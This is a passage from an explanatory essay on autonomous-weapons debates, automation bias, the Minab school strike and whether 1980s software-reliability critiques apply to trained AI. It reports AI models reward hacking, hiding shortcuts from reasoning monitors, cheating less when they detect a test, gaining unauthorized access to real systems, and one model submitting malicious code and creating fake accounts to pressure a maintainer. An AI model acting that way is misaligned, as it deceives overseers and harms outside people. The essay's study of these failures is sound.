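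These arguments soon reached governments. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. A month later, Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for national moratoria, and in November, 117 countries agreed to hold a meeting of experts in 2014, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts.

Lucy Suchman, who helped lead CPSR's debates in the 1980s and co-wrote its critique of Strategic Computing, later joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics in the campaign. At a UN meeting in Geneva in 2016, Suchman argued that distinguishing fighters from civilians takes an awareness of the situation that nobody can fully specify beforehand. CPSR had made a similar point about how computers handle unexpected events.

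There is no known link of this kind for Jacky. Even when Salisbury looked back at Strategic Computing for a national-security audience, Salisbury quoted only Ornstein, Smith and Suchman among the 1980s critics.

The UN talks have lasted more than a decade. They take place under a weapons treaty with 128 member countries, any of which can block a decision. In September 2026 the treaty's expert group agreed on possible elements of an agreement but not on whether it would be binding, its chair told a United Nations meeting. More than 70 countries had said they were ready to negotiate from that text, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026).

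Russia blocked the negotiations they wanted, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. On November 21 the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Activists also blamed the United States, which wants fewer limits on developing these weapons. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign called it "watered-down".

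### When people catch the machine's mistakes

A treaty could require a person to approve every attack, but this would help only if the person sometimes said no. People may accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

People did check a false missile warning in June 1980. Screens at the US bomber command showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. Crews ran to their bombers and started the engines. But officers called the missile-warning center, whose satellites and radars showed no attack, and the numbers on different screens didn't match. The same fault, a failing chip in a communications device, caused another false alarm three days later. The officers were able to check the warning because they had a few minutes and, more importantly, a source of information that the chip could not affect.

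A Patriot crew had neither advantage in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. Their software classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile aimed at their radar. They had about a minute to decide, they received no signal identifying the plane as friendly, and their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They fired, killing both men aboard. Eleven days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy jet that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

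A Pentagon advisory panel found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past as many as 62 Patriot units, so the system had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly plane. Even an error rate of one in a million would have produced several mistakes.

Experiments suggest that the crews were not unusually careless. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 percent of events. Those with a usually reliable aid caught only 59 percent of the events that the aid missed, although the events were visible on their instruments. The participants were students and no lives were at stake, so the gap may be a different size in combat. The study does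 show that an aid can make people worse at the checking they would do without it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a decision closer to a military one in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore increase soldiers' trust in a system without making them better at spotting its errors.

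### The strike on Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The military was using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that gathers intelligence and uses AI to help find targets. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds. This rate gives an idea of how much there was to check, but not of how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams worked at once and planners had probably prepared some targets in advance.

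According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the school's site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. Better image recognition would not necessarily have helped, because a weapon can hit exactly the building it was sent to hit even when that building should never have been on the target list.

Maven's share of the blame is disputed. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) is stronger than the article supports, since the Pentagon review it describes reportedly listed old intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm as factors, along with reliance on Palantir's system. The Pentagon had not released the review by late November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir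 says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Both accounts could be partly true, since Maven may have processed the record correctly and people may still have trusted the result too much. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems had largely done what their designers intended, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They also need an independent source to check it against. In 1980 the officers could call a center with its own sensors, but in the Maven case, rechecking the outdated record would only have confirmed the mistake.

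Under Jacky's definition, Maven is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person actually selects each target, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

The best-known objection from an AI company has the same gap. Two days before the strike, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. He argued that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that they might one day be vital to national defense. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the strike. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in Minab.

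## Do the arguments apply to AI systems that learn?

SDI's critics discussed programs that people wrote line by line, whereas developers train a model such as Claude. They adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. Then they have it attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the numbers again to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

One view is that learning makes the old problems worse. A missile-defense program would at least have had a written specification, however wrong, and code that an engineer could read. Nobody writes down everything a trained model should do, and no line of code contains the rule behind a particular answer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave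 as intended".

The opposite view is that the 1980s arguments don't apply to systems that learn, because they concerned a program that had to work in a war nobody could rehearse. Millions of people try today's models every day, and developers can retrain a model that makes mistakes. Telephone networks became dependable in much the same way. Training may even remove the brittleness that Parnas saw in the AI of his time. A model that has learned from a vast range of examples can often handle a situation nobody planned for, whereas a program with hand-written rules usually needs a new rule.

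Which view fits a given system depends largely on whether people can see its failures and survive them.

### Rewards instead of specifications

A reward is the score a system receives for an attempt during training. The score stands in for what the developers want, but a system can sometimes score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It drove its boat in circles there, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. On average it scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

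Models that write code can do the same thing. Suppose developers ask for a program that sorts lists and check it on three of them. A model can write a program that recognizes those three lists and prints stored answers. The program passes every check but can't sort any other list.

The radar in DARPA's story had a similar gap in its requirements, but an enemy had to find it. In training, a model makes many attempts, and the scoring reinforces any attempt that happens to exploit a gap. This is the best reason to think learning makes the specification problem harder.

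Developers can penalize the shortcuts they spot. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and often mention a shortcut there, but penalizing the mention can backfire. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time, so it scores 0.6 points on average, while a shortcut always scores 1. If developers deduct half a point whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, a shortcut the model mentions scores only 0.5, less than an honest attempt. A shortcut it doesn't mention still scores 1, so training favors taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

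Something like this happened at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report, according to which words related to hacking became 61 percent rarer during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

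If those signs tracked the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen hacks fall from 89 to 80 and thought the problem was shrinking.

This small run did not produce any of Google's released models. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

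### Models that recognize a test

When the Heritage Foundation argued for testing SDI by simulation, it assumed that a program can't tell a simulated attack from a real one. That was reasonable for software that receives the same numbers either way. But a language model reads a description of its whole situation, which may contain signs of a test, such as a company with an implausible name or a password left in plain view. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

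AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

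*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates a model's awareness that it may be in a test from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which it behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in one. A model that always suspected a test, even in real use, and always behaved the same way would pose no special problem for testers.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is therefore more informative in one respect. Its automated audit, which used readings of the model's internal activity, linked the model's treatment of the situation as a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic said little about how the model would otherwise have behaved or how large the difference was.

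peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such a difference on one task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without that line and 7 percent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 percent.

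peralice calls the work "very tentative". Still, a tester who saw only the 7 percent would have underestimated the other rate almost fivefold, and repeating the same test a million times would not have corrected the error. The critics of SDI worried that simulations would leave out something important about the enemy. With a trained model, even a simulation that leaves nothing out can mislead if something in it gives the test away.

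The obvious remedy is a more realistic test. AISI has built a tool that imitates the environments in which companies use models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. They also examined how well the models could distinguish evaluation from real use.

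But a model that can't distinguish tests from real work could mistake real work for a test. If it behaves badly when it believes nothing is real, it could then do so in real work too. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, advises the model "to behave as if the consequences may be real".

### What daily use can correct

SDI's engineers could never have watched a thousand missile attacks and fixed what went wrong, but AI developers come closer to having that chance because people use their systems every day. If a model fails once in ten million conversations and people hold a hundred million a day, it fails about ten times a day. Developers can look for a pattern in those failures and retrain the model.

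In four security tests, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and in August 2026 the company discovered the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many from tests and training, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

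No missile-defense office could have made a search like that, so the comparison with SDI favors today's developers. However, the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months even though a transcript existed. The reviewer in the larger search was also a Claude model. If it misses the same problems as the models it reviews, having it search more transcripts won't uncover them.

Repeating a question doesn't necessarily expose a mistake, either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models five times on a graduate economics exam. When the models answered without explanations, they were right about 55 percent of the time, but they changed their answer to a question only 0.7 times on average across the five rounds. So a user who repeated a question to check a wrong answer would often have received the same answer.

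Developers also keep replacing the models. Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to peralice's line about a benchmark, but Fable 5.2 did, so experience with the older version would have been a poor guide to the newer one.

Everyday use of an AI system mainly shows how it behaves in everyday situations. People could ask a chatbot for help with their work for years without learning how it would advise a commander during a missile alert. If an army used a trained model to give that advice, the 1980s objection would apply almost unchanged, because the first fully realistic test would be the crisis itself.

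### What a machine-checked proof can settle

Mathematical proof could in principle cover cases nobody has tested. Parnas doubted it would help with SDI, partly because the proofs he had seen were only for short programs.

Length is a much smaller obstacle now. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Claude had helped to find. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. An independently written checker checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

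Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the four-color theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem among the other famous theorems that computers had already checked. AI can now help produce a proof far too long for anyone to read, and people can still have good reason to trust it.

A line of proof is not equivalent to a line of program, and a proof about prime numbers doesn't have to account for equipment failures or an adversary. But the same method can prove that a program meets its specification. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, engineers could demand them for much larger programs than Parnas had in mind.

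Someone still has to check that the computer has proved the right statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

Without this step, a valid proof can mislead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, some with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the blog counts 290 theorems with code. In about 38 cases, the code "does not even state, let alone prove" the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who heard that the code had passed Lean's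 checks could easily think Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

Nobody has stated "don't harm people" or "attack only soldiers" as exactly as mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis, so there is nothing comparable to prove about a trained model. Proofs could still cover ordinary software around the model, such as a program that keeps it off the internet. But they would depend on assumptions about how people set that software up, and the setup went wrong in Anthropic's four incidents.

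### Pursuing the wrong goal

Jacky worried that autonomous weapons would fail at their task. A munition that can't distinguish a tank from a truck, for example, may destroy the truck. A better sensor reduces that danger, but a system that competently pursues a wrong goal poses a different one, which greater ability can increase. A "goal" here can mean the result that the system's behavior keeps working toward, as the boat in CoastRunners kept working toward points, even if the system doesn't want anything.

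In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) reported that in the most severe case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. A less capable model might not have been able to write the code or create the accounts.

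The model may have believed that these people were part of the simulation. That would be a factual error, the opposite of the one made at the US warning center when a computer treated a training tape as a real attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way, though its justifications were invalid.

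The model also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a mistaken belief can't easily account for all of the behavior. Other companies' models produced similar results, although the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

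Jacky does not describe this danger in the forum posts or in the summaries of the three texts, although the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The danger was less pressing for critics of programs that could barely keep a vehicle on a road. Unlike CPSR's technical argument, Wiener's warning does not lose force as machines improve.

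AI safety researchers could have reached their version of the argument without reading the 1980s critics. They saw reward hacking in their own training runs and found references to being tested in models' written reasoning. The similarity between the two groups' arguments is therefore weak evidence that Jacky, Parnas or CPSR influenced the field. Citations, or researchers' accounts of what they had read, would be much better evidence.
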